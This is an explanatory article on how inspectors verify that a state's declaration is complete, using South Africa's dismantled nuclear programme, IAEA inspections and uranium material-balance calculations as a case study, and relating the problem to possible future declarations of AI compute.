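# Proving that a state has no covert programme: South Africa, Iraq, Iran and undeclared AI compute

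## What completeness means and why it is hard to verify

Under many arms control agreements, a state declares the weapons, materials or sites covered, and outside inspectors check the declaration. They can usually establish whether the declared items exist. It is much harder to establish that the declaration is complete, meaning that it leaves nothing out, because a state with nothing to hide has no object it can show to prove this. Much of the practical experience with this problem comes from nuclear weapons programmes, but any agreement to limit the computing hardware behind advanced AI would face it too.

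On 24 March 1993, South Africa's president, F. W. de Klerk, told parliament that the country had secretly built six nuclear bombs and had since dismantled them all. In the *Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session* (1993), he said that some countries were alleging that South Africa still had covert nuclear ambitions and had not disclosed all of its enriched uranium, and that he wanted to remove the doubt for good. The CIA's *South Africa* (1993), an item in a secret daily bulletin from the day after the speech, also describes the disclosure as an attempt to end scrutiny at home and abroad.

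De Klerk now had to convince people that the bombs had existed, although he had none to show, and that none were left. Records and leftover parts could show that the programme had been real, but they also made the second claim somewhat harder to believe, because a country that had built six bombs in secret might also have kept one, or the uranium for one. By then South Africa had also belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most of the world's states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, for twenty months without disclosing the programme.

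### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is correct if the items it lists exist in the stated amounts and places. It is complete if it omits nothing the state should have declared.

Staff at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks states' nuclear declarations, settled on the terms "correctness" and "completeness" in the early 1990s. *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of conversations with IAEA veterans from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), includes one staff member's recollection of the discussion. They met in the office of Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, to debate whether correctness already implied completeness, and decided that it did not. Correctness meant only that a state had what it said it had, while completeness also required that there be no undeclared material or activities.

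Suppose a state declares 100 drums of uranium in a single storehouse. An inspector can count the drums, weigh them, take a sample from each and compare the results with the list. Each check has a definite answer, and the work ends with the hundredth drum. Ruling out a 101st drum is harder, because it could be in the next building or on a farm 600 km away, and nobody has a complete list of hiding places to search. Finding one extra drum would prove the declaration incomplete, but an inspector could search a thousand buildings, find nothing, and still not have proved it complete.

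Inspectors can still gather evidence about the 101st drum. They can work out how much uranium the plant could have produced, compare its electricity use with its reported output, and check former workers' accounts against the logbooks. If the findings are consistent, an extra drum becomes less likely. How much less likely depends on whether the checks would have found a discrepancy if there had been one. Somebody then has to decide how much evidence is enough, and people may disagree about that even if they agree about every drum in the storehouse.

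A declaration can also be complete only against some rule about what belongs in it. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes a plant near Johannesburg that turned slurry from gold mines into crude uranium oxide. South Africa correctly left the plant off its declaration, because the full reporting rules do not apply to uranium at that early stage. The declaration covered material and facilities as they stood in September 1991, and the NPT did not oblige de Klerk to reveal past activities, including bombs that no longer existed. But inspectors could hardly judge the declaration without that history, because the amount of uranium a country ought to have today depends on how much it has made, used and lost.

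### The treaty, the agency and the material

The NPT opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other member promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards, which are the accounting, inspection and monitoring the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The Vienna-based IAEA dates from 1957 and applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

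A state without nuclear weapons that joins the NPT signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement and must then send the IAEA an initial report, the first full list of its nuclear material. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) gives the deadline as 30 days after the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. South Africa's agreement took effect on 16 September 1991, and the government submitted its report on 30 October, the last day allowed. The IAEA uses the initial report to build an inventory for the state, which it updates using later reports and its own checks.

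In South Africa the material at issue was uranium. About 0.7 percent of natural uranium is U-235, which can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Almost all the rest is U-238, which cannot. Enrichment raises the share of U-235. Uranium counts as highly enriched (HEU) once that share reaches 20 percent, and weapons usually use 80 percent or more. An enrichment plant separates incoming uranium, without creating any U-235, into a richer stream (the product) and a poorer one (depleted uranium, or tails).

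An enrichment plant separates uranium isotopes without creating or destroying them, so the U-235 that enters must equal the U-235 that leaves plus whatever remains inside. A tonne of natural uranium contains about 7 kg of U-235. If the product holds 4 kg and the tails hold 2 kg, about 1 kg is missing. It may be stuck in the pipework, a technician may have measured the tails badly, or somebody may have taken it. This comparison is called a material balance, and it cannot be done properly without the tails, even though they look like waste.

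The IAEA judges how large a gap matters by the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of material from which it cannot rule out that one bomb could be made, allowing for losses in manufacture. The figure is 25 kg of U-235 for HEU and 10 tonnes for natural uranium, which a state would first have to enrich. At 90 percent enrichment, 25 kg of U-235 comes to about 28 kg of metal. Uranium is so dense that this would fill only about a litre and a half, which a state could hide in a great many places. The IAEA also estimates that a state with everything else prepared could turn HEU metal into finished bomb components in seven to ten days, so a state with a hidden stock of the metal would already have done most of the work of making a weapon.

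### What Iraq changed

The standard safeguards agreement has, from the start, applied to all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful activities, whether or not the state has declared it. In practice, for about twenty years, inspectors worked facility by facility, according to the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*. They verified declared material at declared sites and looked for secret production at those same sites, particularly research reactors. They did not try to establish that there was no undeclared material elsewhere in the country.

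This suited the danger that the NPT's drafters had in mind, the diversion of material from peaceful uses to weapons. Taking uranium out of a civilian plant creates a discrepancy in the plant's accounts, which an auditor has a fair chance of finding. Auditors cannot detect a separate programme this way if its material was never in the accounts.

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered an extensive secret effort to produce nuclear weapons in Iraq, which the IAEA had been inspecting regularly for years. That November, Douglas Hogg, a British Foreign Office minister, told the UK Parliament in a written answer (Hansard, 1991) that the IAEA's reports on Iraq's declared facilities had not indicated any significant diversion, but that Iraq had circumvented safeguards. As far as anyone could tell from those inspections, Iraq's declaration had been correct, but it was far from complete. Inspectors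 also had little experience to draw on, because nobody had definitively located a covert nuclear programme before 1991, according to *Detect, Dismantle, and Disarm*, a study of IAEA work in four countries.

In September 1991 the IAEA's General Conference, the yearly meeting of its member states, asked Blix to verify that South Africa's inventory was complete. In 1992 inspectors had difficulty verifying North Korea's initial report, and the IAEA later counted North Korea and Iraq as known cases of states failing their safeguards obligations. In 1993 the IAEA began improving how it checked completeness. This work led in 1997 to the Additional Protocol, a voluntary addition to a safeguards agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. In 1999 the IAEA drew its first "broader conclusion", a finding that all nuclear material in a state remained in peaceful use.

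Even the broader conclusion is a statement about what the IAEA has found. The agency draws it when it sees no indication that the state has diverted declared material or has undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. The IAEA acknowledges that absolute assurance is impossible and says it aims for credible assurance.

At the request of the General Conference, a team of senior IAEA inspectors spent much of 1992 checking whether South Africa's declared nuclear inventory was correct and complete. To check correctness, they measured the declared uranium. To check completeness, they audited old plant records, calculated material balances and visited sites, including some the IAEA had chosen. One of these was Vastrap, an air force target range in the Kalahari Desert, where the team saw a corrugated-metal building with a large concrete ramp inside, took samples, and found no evidence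 of nuclear testing. In September the IAEA reported that the team had "found no evidence" that the inventory was incomplete.

Half a year later de Klerk disclosed the bombs. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reports that Vastrap had two shafts for underground nuclear tests, which South Africa had completed in 1976 and 1977 before abandoning the site. The 1992 findings were not false, because the team had been looking for signs of a test, and shafts are only preparation for one. The uranium from the bombs was in the inventory too, because South Africa had melted it down and returned it to the civilian stock before the agreement took effect. But anyone who had read "no evidence" as "no weapons programme" would have been wrong. The best clue was the amount of HEU in the declaration, which inspectors could check by weighing. One veteran recalls in the PNNL conversations that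 South Africa had declared far more HEU than its research reactor could account for, and that the IAEA would have had to raise the matter if de Klerk had not.

How well verification goes depends heavily on the state being inspected. *Detect, Dismantle, and Disarm* compares South Africa, Iraq, Libya and North Korea and finds that technical capability was never the limiting factor. Inspectors finished reasonably quickly where the government wanted to demonstrate compliance, and slowly or not at all where it did not. This helps an honest state, but it gives other states less reassurance, because a government with one well-hidden site can still be very helpful at all the others.

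Other governments also do not treat all cooperative states alike. Robert Kelley took part in the weapons inspections in South Africa, Iraq and Libya, and Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, contrasts two countries that gave up their programmes voluntarily. South Africa was trusted to keep large amounts of highly enriched uranium (HEU) under ordinary safeguards. Libya had to give up even a storage cylinder of uranium hexafluoride, the feed material for enrichment plants. The IAEA's rules were the same for both, and the pressure on Libya came from outside the agency. One lesson Kelley draws is that some people may refuse to accept a successful denuclearization.

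### Hidden computing power

A state may one day have to answer a similar question about AI. Training and running large AI models takes an enormous amount of calculation, and developers do most of it on AI chips (also called accelerators), processors that carry out great numbers of simple arithmetic operations at once. Training a leading model occupies many thousands of these chips for weeks or months. They sit in racks inside data centres, buildings that provide electricity, cooling and fast connections between machines. The industry calls the resulting processing capacity "compute".

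Governments might agree to limit the use of AI compute, for instance by capping the size of training runs or pausing work on the most capable systems. A state that kept to such a limit would be giving up an advantage on the understanding that its rivals were doing the same, so it would want to know that none of them was running a data centre it had not declared. Inspectors could count the chips in a declared building, but that count would not reveal undeclared compute, meaning AI chips or data centres above an agreed threshold that a state has left out of its declaration.

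As of December 2026, no international regime checks whether a state has declared all of its AI compute. No treaty requires states to declare their AI chips or data centres, and no international body has the right to inspect them. Governments have not agreed on a threshold for what should be declared, so a state publishing a complete list today would have to decide for itself what to include.

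## Choosing what to declare and when: South Africa, 1989 to 1993

South Africa's bombs were gun-type devices, the simplest kind of nuclear weapon. A propellant charge fires one piece of HEU down a barrel into another, and together they can sustain an explosive chain reaction. The design uses HEU inefficiently. Each device held about 55 kg, according to *South Africa's Secret Nuclear Weapons* (1994) by the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), a research group in Washington.

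The uranium came from a pilot enrichment plant beside the Pelindaba nuclear research centre, near Pretoria, which produced its first HEU in January 1978. Scientists at what later became the Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC) built the first devices. In 1979 the government transferred the work to Armscor, the state arms manufacturer, which built a factory called Circle inside a vehicle-testing ground about 15 km from Pelindaba. When the programme ended, South Africa had six finished devices and parts of a seventh, including its uranium core. Kelley (2020), in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme*, counts only five of the six as weapons, because the other could be used only for an underground test.

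The government wanted the bombs mainly to bring Western powers to its aid. According to Stumpf (1995), South Africa would at first neither confirm nor deny that it had them. If Soviet-backed forces in Angola threatened its territory, it would consider telling the United States privately, and if that brought no help, it might carry out a test. South Africa never got past the first stage. Waldo Stumpf headed the AEC and chaired the committee that dismantled the bombs, so he is an insider with an interest in defending his own record.

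By late 1989 the threat had receded, as Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Cold War was ending. De Klerk, who became president that September, wanted to end the country's isolation. *I at Least Want to Be Guilty*, a book chapter on the foreign pressure on South Africa, adds that white leaders expected majority rule and did not want the African National Congress (ANC), the main anti-apartheid movement, to inherit the arsenal.

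| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 1989 | De Klerk approves a plan to dismantle the bombs and join the NPT |
| 26 February 1990 | He signs the written order |
| July 1990 | Work starts on the first bomb |
| 10 July 1991 | South Africa joins the NPT |
| 5–6 September 1991 | The last HEU from the bombs returns to the AEC, at night |
| 16 September 1991 | The safeguards agreement takes effect |
| 20 September 1991 | The IAEA's General Conference asks for a check on completeness |
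| 30 October 1991 | South Africa submits its initial report |
| September 1992 | The IAEA reports no evidence that the inventory is incomplete |
| 24 March 1993 | De Klerk tells parliament about the bombs |

### Admitting the uranium but not the bombs

The government worked out very early what it would admit. *Main Points Arising from Luncheon on 14 November 1989* (Carter, 1989), quoted at some length in *I at Least Want to Be Guilty*, is a foreign ministry official's note of a meeting with the AEC. The AEC expected inspectors with sensitive equipment to find traces of uranium enriched to 95 percent in the pilot plant, and even three years of cleaning would probably not remove them all. South Africa would therefore have to admit the enrichment. It could still melt down the bomb cores, though, and the note continues: "Manufacture of weapons however need never be admitted."

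Three months later, *Phasing Out of the RSA's Nuclear Weapons Capability* (de Villiers, 1990) made this a formal AEC proposal to dismantle the bombs, conceal that South Africa had made them, and admit only to producing HEU. De Klerk signed the authorisation, *Dismantling of Nuclear Weapons* (Republic of South Africa, 1990), eleven days later.

This was a cover story, but the government still showed inspectors all of the uranium. Highly enriched uranium is the hardest part of a bomb to obtain, so a government that meant to keep a weapon would have hidden some of it and talked freely about the past.

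The plan was possible under the NPT because neither the treaty nor the safeguards agreement covered past activities. Kelley writes that the sudden appearance of so much HEU raised eyebrows, but that South Africa had no duty to say where it had come from. The order of events therefore mattered. South Africa dismantled the bombs before 10 July 1991, when it joined the NPT and gave up any right to them. The last of their uranium reached the AEC eight weeks later, but ten days before the safeguards agreement that required the government to declare it.

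PPNN's *South Africa's Nuclear Deterrent Programme and Non-Proliferation Policy* (1993) summarises four reasons for the silence, which South Africans gave at a workshop in Zimbabwe nine days after the speech. The first three were that the country was in a political transition, that the IAEA was focused on Iraq and South Africa feared similar treatment, and that the treaty did not require an announcement. The fourth, that talks on a nuclear-free Africa could not go on amid such uncertainty, is really a reason for speaking up. Stumpf attributes the silence to Iraq and the strife at home. He has written that the confrontation between Iraq and the IAEA convinced the government that the world could easily brand South Africa a second nuclear outlaw. Nic von Wielligh, also of the AEC, recalled a worry that the people who had blown up Saddam Hussein's facilities might come to South Africa intending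 to do the same.

The fear was probably real, but it cannot explain the original decision. AEC officials were already discussing permanent denial in November 1989, nine months before Iraq invaded Kuwait and about a year and a half before inspectors began destroying Iraqi equipment. At most, the events in Iraq gave the government a reason to keep to a plan it already had.

Stumpf also describes that plan as one to make no announcement before accession, which suggests a delay, but in the archive papers the secrecy has no end date. Armscor's work at Circle fits the papers better. Workers took out walls, broke up the concrete floor of the uranium section and cleaned until radiation fell to background levels. An Armscor official told ISIS that they wanted the room clean enough to deny the programme plausibly, and that several of them did not believe it would ever come out. The 1993 disclosure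 most likely came late because nobody had planned to make one.

### What the inspectors saw in 1992

The General Conference made its request four days after the safeguards agreement took effect, according to *Verificación nuclear en Sudafrica*, an account by IAEA staff members von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos. The request concerned "the completeness of the inventory of South Africa's nuclear installations and material", and the UN General Assembly made a similar one in November. Stumpf points out that these words cover material and installations but not programmes that had already ended, so on his reading South Africa could answer fully without mentioning nuclear weapons.

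The team met AEC officials five times between December 1991 and August 1992. South Africa had issued a standing invitation to go anywhere at any time ("within reason", Stumpf adds). The IAEA reported that the team saw every place it asked to see. Two of those places had been part of the weapons programme.

The first was Vastrap, which the IAEA had picked from information it had received. The team's hosts said the air force used the corrugated-metal building there for storage and as a workshop. Armscor had put up a shed of this kind over one of the two test shafts a few years earlier, and in 1992 the inspectors were almost certainly standing on top of that shaft. Barletta and Ellington (1999), in *South Africa’s Nuclear Weapons Program*, date the work to June–October 1988, while Stumpf puts it in 1987. The government had wanted to know how quickly it could carry out a test, so technicians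 pumped the water out of the shaft and lowered a probe to see whether it was still intact. They carried the water away in containers, because a wet patch in the desert might have alerted an intelligence agency, and the military held target practice nearby as cover.

At Pelindaba the team visited Building 5000, which stands in a valley away from the main site. The IAEA had learned of it from Western intelligence. The AEC described the building as a general-purpose critical facility, where physicists bring nuclear material together until it just sustains a chain reaction. It said its reactor group had abandoned the building in the early 1980s. The team found it empty apart from some waste and old equipment, and took samples. According to ISIS, scientists had used Building 5000 in the late 1970s to bring the HEU for a gun-type device briefly to criticality, which gave them confidence that the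 bomb would work. They never loaded it with HEU again, even for civilian experiments, so the AEC's term "general-purpose" was too broad.

A smaller case of the same thing occurred at Mossel Bay, on the southern coast. The AEC said that it had once chosen a site there for a research reactor and later dropped the project. The team did not visit because nobody had built anything there. ISIS says that the reactor could also have made plutonium and tritium, a form of hydrogen that can increase a bomb's yield, and that the weapons programme had paid for the work until 1985.

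Stumpf later said of the inspections, "They never asked us, so we never had to lie." That is too kind to his side, because the team did ask about Vastrap and Building 5000. The answers may have been literally true by 1992, when the air force may well have kept its stores in the shed, but they steered the inspectors away from the history that made both places of interest to them.

None of this made the IAEA's finding wrong, and the Secretariat, the IAEA's permanent staff, had no other information pointing to undeclared sites or uranium. South Africa did not have to include the disused building or the shed on its list of facilities. It also did not have to include Circle, the bomb factory where it had done most of the work, which by then held no nuclear material. The inspectors had gone to the sites they had been tipped off about, and Circle does not appear among the places they visited.

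The finding was based on measurements and years of plant records where it concerned the uranium, although the team's calculation for the pilot plant showed a discrepancy that took much longer to resolve. The finding was almost no evidence of whether there had been a weapons programme, because the site visits would have looked much the same in a country that had never built a bomb.

### How the silence broke down

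The weak point in the plan was the stock of weapons-grade uranium, the one thing the government had declared honestly. Von Wielligh recalled that the initial report was on the table at the first formal meeting with the IAEA team, and that its opening page declared a few hundred kilograms of the material. The inspectors asked no questions about it and the AEC volunteered nothing. But ISIS reports that the inspectors soon suspected a past weapons programme, mainly because of the large stock of weapons-grade metal at Pelindaba. Three of them later explained that their first task in 1992 had been to make sure South Africa had declared all its material.

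Western governments already suspected South Africa of having a weapons programme. Before it joined the NPT, CIA analysts had warned that the IAEA would have to devise safeguards for an ostensibly non-nuclear country that probably had nuclear weapons and a lot of highly enriched uranium.

The IAEA could not share its suspicions, because its rules protect what states tell it in confidence, and South Africa insisted that it follow them strictly. But leaks began at once. The press first reported that the uranium existed, then published estimates of how much there was. On 8 October 1992, a month after the IAEA's report, a trade newsletter claimed that inspectors had found signs of bomb work at Building 5000. The story, which Barletta and Ellington record, got some details wrong. Its unnamed sources described spherical cores for a more advanced weapon, but the building's known use was for a gun-type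 one.

The ANC, which was about to share power and had good reason to want to know, stepped up its own inquiries late that year and alleged that the government might have hidden weapons-grade material from the IAEA. In February 1993 the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Said to Consider Plan to Buy S. Africa Uranium* reported that Pretoria had asked Washington to buy its weapons-grade stock, and that American officials were not sure it had disclosed the full amount. De Klerk complained in his speech that the allegations were taking on "the dimensions of a campaign" and harming the nuclear industry's efforts to export high-technology products. The CIA judged that the press reports and the scrutiny had probably forced him to act.

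### The case for and against waiting

South Africa benefited from keeping quiet. It dismantled its bombs without foreign inspectors or a public quarrel, and kept the subject out of the most delicate months of the negotiations over apartheid. It also received the benefits of treaty membership before it confessed. By the time de Klerk disclosed the programme, the United States had lifted its nuclear sanctions and South Africa had returned to the IAEA's General Conference after twelve years away. It is impossible to know whether these would have followed a full confession anyway, but officials in 1991 had some reason not to take the risk.

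Because South Africa disclosed its nuclear weapons late, fewer people believed the truth when it came. De Klerk cited the IAEA's 1992 finding as proof of good faith in the same speech that revealed what South Africa had not told the inspectors. The ANC welcomed the disclosure and immediately asked for more information. Green Left's *ANC demands full truth on nuclear weapons* quotes an estimate by Gary Milhollin, an American weapons expert, that six bombs would have needed 150 kg of enriched uranium. That left 250 kg of South Africa's supposed stock unexplained, enough for ten more bombs at the same rate.

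The gap came mostly from Milhollin's assumption that each bomb used 25 kg, when the South African design used more than twice that. ISIS estimates 55 kg per device, so six devices and the seventh core would account for 385 kg. It estimates the plant's whole output of uranium enriched above 80 percent at about 400 kg, which leaves very little over. De Klerk could have made these figures much easier for outsiders to check, but The Independent reported that he would not say how much weapons-grade uranium the country still had. States normally keep such inventories confidential, but South Africa had just admitted to hiding six bombs and was asking for more trust than a normal state does.

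The speech was not quite a full account either. De Klerk said that South Africa had never acquired nuclear weapons technology or materials from another country. ISIS reports that the AEC obtained a small stock of tritium from Israel and other sources in the mid-1970s. That is hard to reconcile with his claim, even if, as AEC officials said, their research on raising the bombs' yield did not use the tritium.

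The government could have told the IAEA in confidence, but the secret would probably have got out soon, as news of the uranium stock did. A better time to disclose the weapons programme was 30 October 1991, when the government handed in its initial report. Until then it could argue that it should first get the uranium out of the bombs and under safeguards. By that date there were no bombs left for anyone to seize, and the inspectors were already guessing at the programme. The government stayed silent for nearly seventeen more months, which mostly gave suspicion time to grow.

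The fear of being treated like Iraq also turned out to be exaggerated, at least by 1993. Most of the inspectors who came after the speech had been working in Iraq and arrived expecting lies, but Kelley, one of the inspectors, recalls the tension lasting only a day or two. Stumpf said years later that 1991, when South Africa signed the treaty, would have been the right time to admit to the programme, though he still doubted the newspapers would have seen any difference between his country and Saddam Hussein's.

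## Checking the declared uranium against the plant's history

The IAEA had to work out how much HEU South Africa could ever have made, because weighing the HEU declared in October 1991 could not show whether the government had kept some back. This was easier because the pilot enrichment plant, known as the Y Plant, had produced all of the country's HEU before closing in February 1990.

The team began with the AEC's own books. The plant's records of HEU sent out matched the records of HEU received at the AEC's metal and fuel workshops, and both matched the declaration. But they would also have matched if staff had never recorded a batch. The team therefore did two calculations that are harder to defeat with false records. It compared the U-235 that went into the plant with the U-235 that came out, and it reconstructed how the plant had run to estimate how much HEU it could have produced.

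### Balancing the U-235

The IAEA did not publish its figures, but Cochran (1994) reconstructed much of the balance in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*. The paper, from the American environmental group the Natural Resources Defense Council, used numbers that Stumpf had made public the year before in a talk at South Africa's Washington embassy.

Uranium that goes into an enrichment plant comes out as HEU, as low-enriched uranium (LEU, with less than 20 percent U-235) or as tails. Let F be the mass of natural uranium fed in, and let H, L and T be the masses of HEU, LEU and tails that come out. The small letters f, h, l and t stand for the fraction of U-235 in each. Over the life of the plant, and leaving aside anything stuck in the pipework:

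F = H + L + T

f × F = h × H + l × L + t × T

The upper equation balances all the uranium, and the lower one balances the U-235 alone. Inspectors wanted to know h × H, the mass of U-235 in the HEU. Substituting the upper equation into the lower one removes F and gives:

h × H = [h / (h − f)] × [(f − t) × T − (l − f) × L]

A kilogram of natural uranium holds 7.11 grams of U-235, and a kilogram of Y Plant tails held 4.56 grams on average. So the plant had removed about 2.55 grams of U-235 for every kilogram of tails in storage. South Africa had about 370,643 kg of tails, so if the plant had made only HEU, that HEU would have contained roughly 950 kg of U-235.

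The plant had also made some reactor fuel, and it had produced tails for months at a time while filling with uranium, before any HEU emerged. Cochran subtracted the tails that both had produced and arrived at about 758 kg of U-235 in the HEU available for weapons. The allowance for filling the plant was largely a guess. An earlier draft, *High-Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons* (Cochran, 1993), put it at four and a half months in all, which the published paper raised to fourteen. This hardly changed the estimate of South Africa's HEU stock, but together with other revisions it more than doubled the stated error.

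### A large error from the waste

A much bigger uncertainty came from the tails. The AEC had measured its enriched uranium precisely, but the plant's managers put little financial value on the tails and had no formal programme for measuring them. Operators stored the tails in cylinders as uranium hexafluoride, typically in five or six layers, and the U-235 content varied between 0.2 and 0.6 percent over the years. Nobody mixed the contents, so a sample from one layer might not match the next. The number of cylinders is also unclear, since Cochran gives about 600 and Stumpf more than 270.

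The AEC put the average U-235 content of the tails at 0.456 percent, with a standard error of 0.071 percentage points. To see how this affects the HEU estimate, treat every other quantity as exact. If σ stands for the standard error, then:

σ(h × H) = [h / (h − f)] × T × σ(t)

For HEU at 90 percent enrichment, h / (h − f) is 1.008, so the standard error is 1.008 × 370,643 kg × 0.00071, or about 265 kg of U-235. About 95 percent of the time, the true value lies within two standard errors of the estimate, which here is about 530 kg either side. South Africa published a figure of 526 kg. (The abstract of Cochran's paper gives 256 kg, apparently by swapping two digits.) At 25 kg per significant quantity, one badly measured number creates an uncertainty of about 21 significant quantities.

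The error is so large because the waste, or tails, held nearly 1,700 kg of U-235, far more than the HEU did. The calculation also depends on the difference between 0.711 and 0.456 percent. That difference is only 0.255 percentage points, so an error of 0.071 percentage points is more than a quarter of it.

The actual discrepancy between the calculated and declared HEU was much smaller. South Africa said that 526 kg was more than five times the discrepancy, which puts the discrepancy below about 105 kg. Cochran guessed that it was above 88 kg, because otherwise officials would have said "six times", but conceded that it could be less. He also inferred that South Africa had declared less HEU than the calculation predicted, because otherwise nobody would have worried.

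| Quantity | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| U-235 in the natural uranium | 0.711 percent | Official |
| Average U-235 in the tails | 0.456 percent, standard error 0.071 points | Official |
| Two-standard-error uncertainty in the HEU's U-235 | 526 kg | Official |
| Upper limit on the discrepancy | about 105 kg | Follows from an official statement |
| Mass of tails | 370,643 kg | South African estimate, unpublished, which Cochran obtained from other sources |
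| Lower limit on the discrepancy | 88 kg | Cochran's inference |
| U-235 in the HEU, by calculation | about 758 kg | Cochran's estimate |
| U-235 in the HEU South Africa declared | about 662 kg | Cochran's estimate |

The AEC said the missing U-235 was in the tails. This was quite plausible, because a discrepancy of 100 kg would disappear if the tails averaged 0.483 percent U-235 rather than 0.456, and an error of that size was well within the AEC's stated margin. Cochran objected that a better measurement might just as easily lower the average and increase the discrepancy.

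On these figures, the balance was weak evidence of whether South Africa had hidden any HEU. Suppose it had hidden HEU containing 250 kg of U-235, enough for about five of its bombs. If the measurement errors followed a bell curve, a discrepancy of 100 kg would have been almost as likely in that case as if South Africa had hidden nothing. An inspector who raised the alarm only when the discrepancy exceeded 530 kg would have had about a one-in-seven chance of detecting the hidden HEU.

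Cochran's estimate of the declared HEU stock also seemed too high to fit South Africa's account. He put the stock at the equivalent of 735 kg at 90 percent enrichment, which he thought was enough for twelve bombs, while the AEC said that it had barely had enough for six. Cochran suggested that the excess was less enriched than the bomb-makers wanted.

A later and more detailed estimate supports this. Albright (2015), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa*, puts the plant's total output at about 990 kg of HEU containing 677 kg of U-235, an average enrichment of only 68 percent. About 478 kg, mostly at 80 or 90 percent, went to the weapons programme. Of this, 385 kg went into the seven bomb cores, 88 kg became scrap that the AEC recycled, and about 6 kg was lost. Another 92 kg at 90 percent went into fuel for power reactors. That is more high-grade uranium than the roughly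 400 kg that ISIS, where Albright works, estimated in 1994, but it leaves no unexplained stockpile.

### Reconstructing what the plant could have made

The balance has another weakness, which better measurements would not fix. The mass of uranium fed in drops out of the formula, so the answer depends on the tails South Africa chose to show. If the AEC had run the plant for some months on undeclared uranium and hidden both the HEU and the tails, the remaining figures would still have balanced. To rule this out, inspectors needed to know when the plant had run and how well.

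Engineers measure an enrichment plant's capacity in separative work units (SWU), which quantify the effort needed to separate the isotopes. Cochran's figures imply that the Y Plant used about 158 SWU to produce a kilogram of 90 percent HEU. The online Nuclear Weapon Archive, citing a 1997 work by Albright and colleagues, lists the plant's capacity as 10,000 to 15,000 SWU a year, enough for 60 to 90 kg of 93 percent HEU. The plant produced HEU for about nine and a half years, so it could have made HEU containing 530 to 800 kg of U-235. Albright's 677 kg is well within that range, but the range spans more than ten significant quantities.

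The IAEA team narrowed the range by going through the plant's history, since an analyst who assumed steady production would have counted HEU that the plant never made. The whole plant first ran in March 1977 but yielded no HEU for ten months. An enrichment plant passes gas through a long series of stages, each of which enriches it slightly, and HEU emerges at the top only once the whole series has filled and settled. In August 1979 the uranium hexafluoride accidentally reacted with the hydrogen that carried it through the plant, which stopped operations until April 1980. The AEC then withdrew no HEU until July 1981. For about six months in 1986 the plant made LEU for the Koeberg nuclear power station.

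For the 1992 report, the team had checked records at random and looked closely at periods when production fluctuated. The later analysis covered the plant's whole working life, which was possible only because the AEC had kept its old logs. *Vérification du nucléaire en Afrique du Sud*, the French edition of Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos's 1995 account, describes several thousand operating records that showed the state of the plant day by day. The inspectors could tell from these records which separation units had been working, how much uranium had gone in, how enriched it was, and how much product and tails had come out. One inspector recalls in the PNNL conversations that they had to recreate fifteen years of operations with hand calculators.

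Electricity records offered a check on the logs. The South African process used a lot of power, so a long production run during a supposed shutdown should have shown up in the plant's electricity use. But the records began only in 1980, after the plant had made the HEU for the first bomb. They were also better evidence of whether the plant was running than of what it was making, because the same machinery could produce a little HEU or a lot of LEU.

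The team also had to allow for uranium that went into the plant and never came out as usable gas. The AEC supplied technical reports on chemical losses, which were specific to the plant's gas mixture and construction materials and had reduced its output. According to Albright's breakdown, about 237 kg of HEU, containing 99 kg of U-235, left the plant in filters and powder, and the AEC then had to recover it. If inspectors had ignored this kind of material, they could have wrongly accused South Africa of hiding it.

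The AEC could also have made much more HEU with the same effort by feeding the plant uranium that was already partly enriched. South Africa had imported LEU in 1981 outside safeguards and would not name the supplier or show the shipping documents. The team analysed samples and, according to the IAEA's 1992 report, found no evidence that imported LEU had gone into the enrichment plants.

The main advantage of the capacity check is that it did not use the badly measured tails, but it relied on logs that the AEC had written and supplied, so it was not independent of South Africa. To check for forgery, the inspectors asked the FBI and agencies in other countries to date samples of the records, and the dates were right. A forger would also have had to make years of entries on feed, product, equipment and power agree with one another.

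### Why the discrepancy shrank

In 1992 the IAEA reported an "apparent discrepancy" in the Y Plant's U-235 balance. Members of the team made four more visits over the following year, partly to look into it. The IAEA said that by September 1993, clarifications from the AEC and a closer reading of the records had substantially reduced the discrepancy.

Baeckmann and colleagues single out the records of HEU that the AEC recovered after the plant closed. When workers dismantle an enrichment plant and clean its parts, they find uranium that had stuck inside. This uranium counts as missing HEU in the material balance until somebody measures it and adds it to the stock. According to Albright, South Africa stated in 1991 that the plant had produced about 921 kg of HEU, and about 70 kg more was recovered or measured after the plant closed. This material averaged 42 percent enrichment, so 70 kg would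 contain about 30 kg of U-235. If this is largely the material that the inspectors meant, it would account for roughly a third of the original discrepancy.

The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2014), a chapter by the former IAEA safeguards chief Olli Heinonen, instead attributes the match between the figures to counting previously unreported HEU from the weapons programme. This is hard to reconcile with the IAEA's finding that the HEU from the bombs was already under safeguards when South Africa's safeguards agreement took effect in 1991.

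The IAEA found it "reasonable to conclude" that the U-235 in the plant's products and tails was consistent with the uranium fed in, and that the HEU the plant could have produced was consistent with the amount declared. "Consistent" meant that any remaining gap was no larger than expected from old operating and accounting records. The report gave neither the size of that gap nor a margin of error for the capacity estimate.

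This was still a stronger finding than the one in 1992. The team could now explain why the plant had made as much HEU as it had, and no more, using evidence that did not depend on the tails. But it could not be certain, because a single South African bomb core contained about 50 kg of U-235, less than a tenth of the published uncertainty in the balance.

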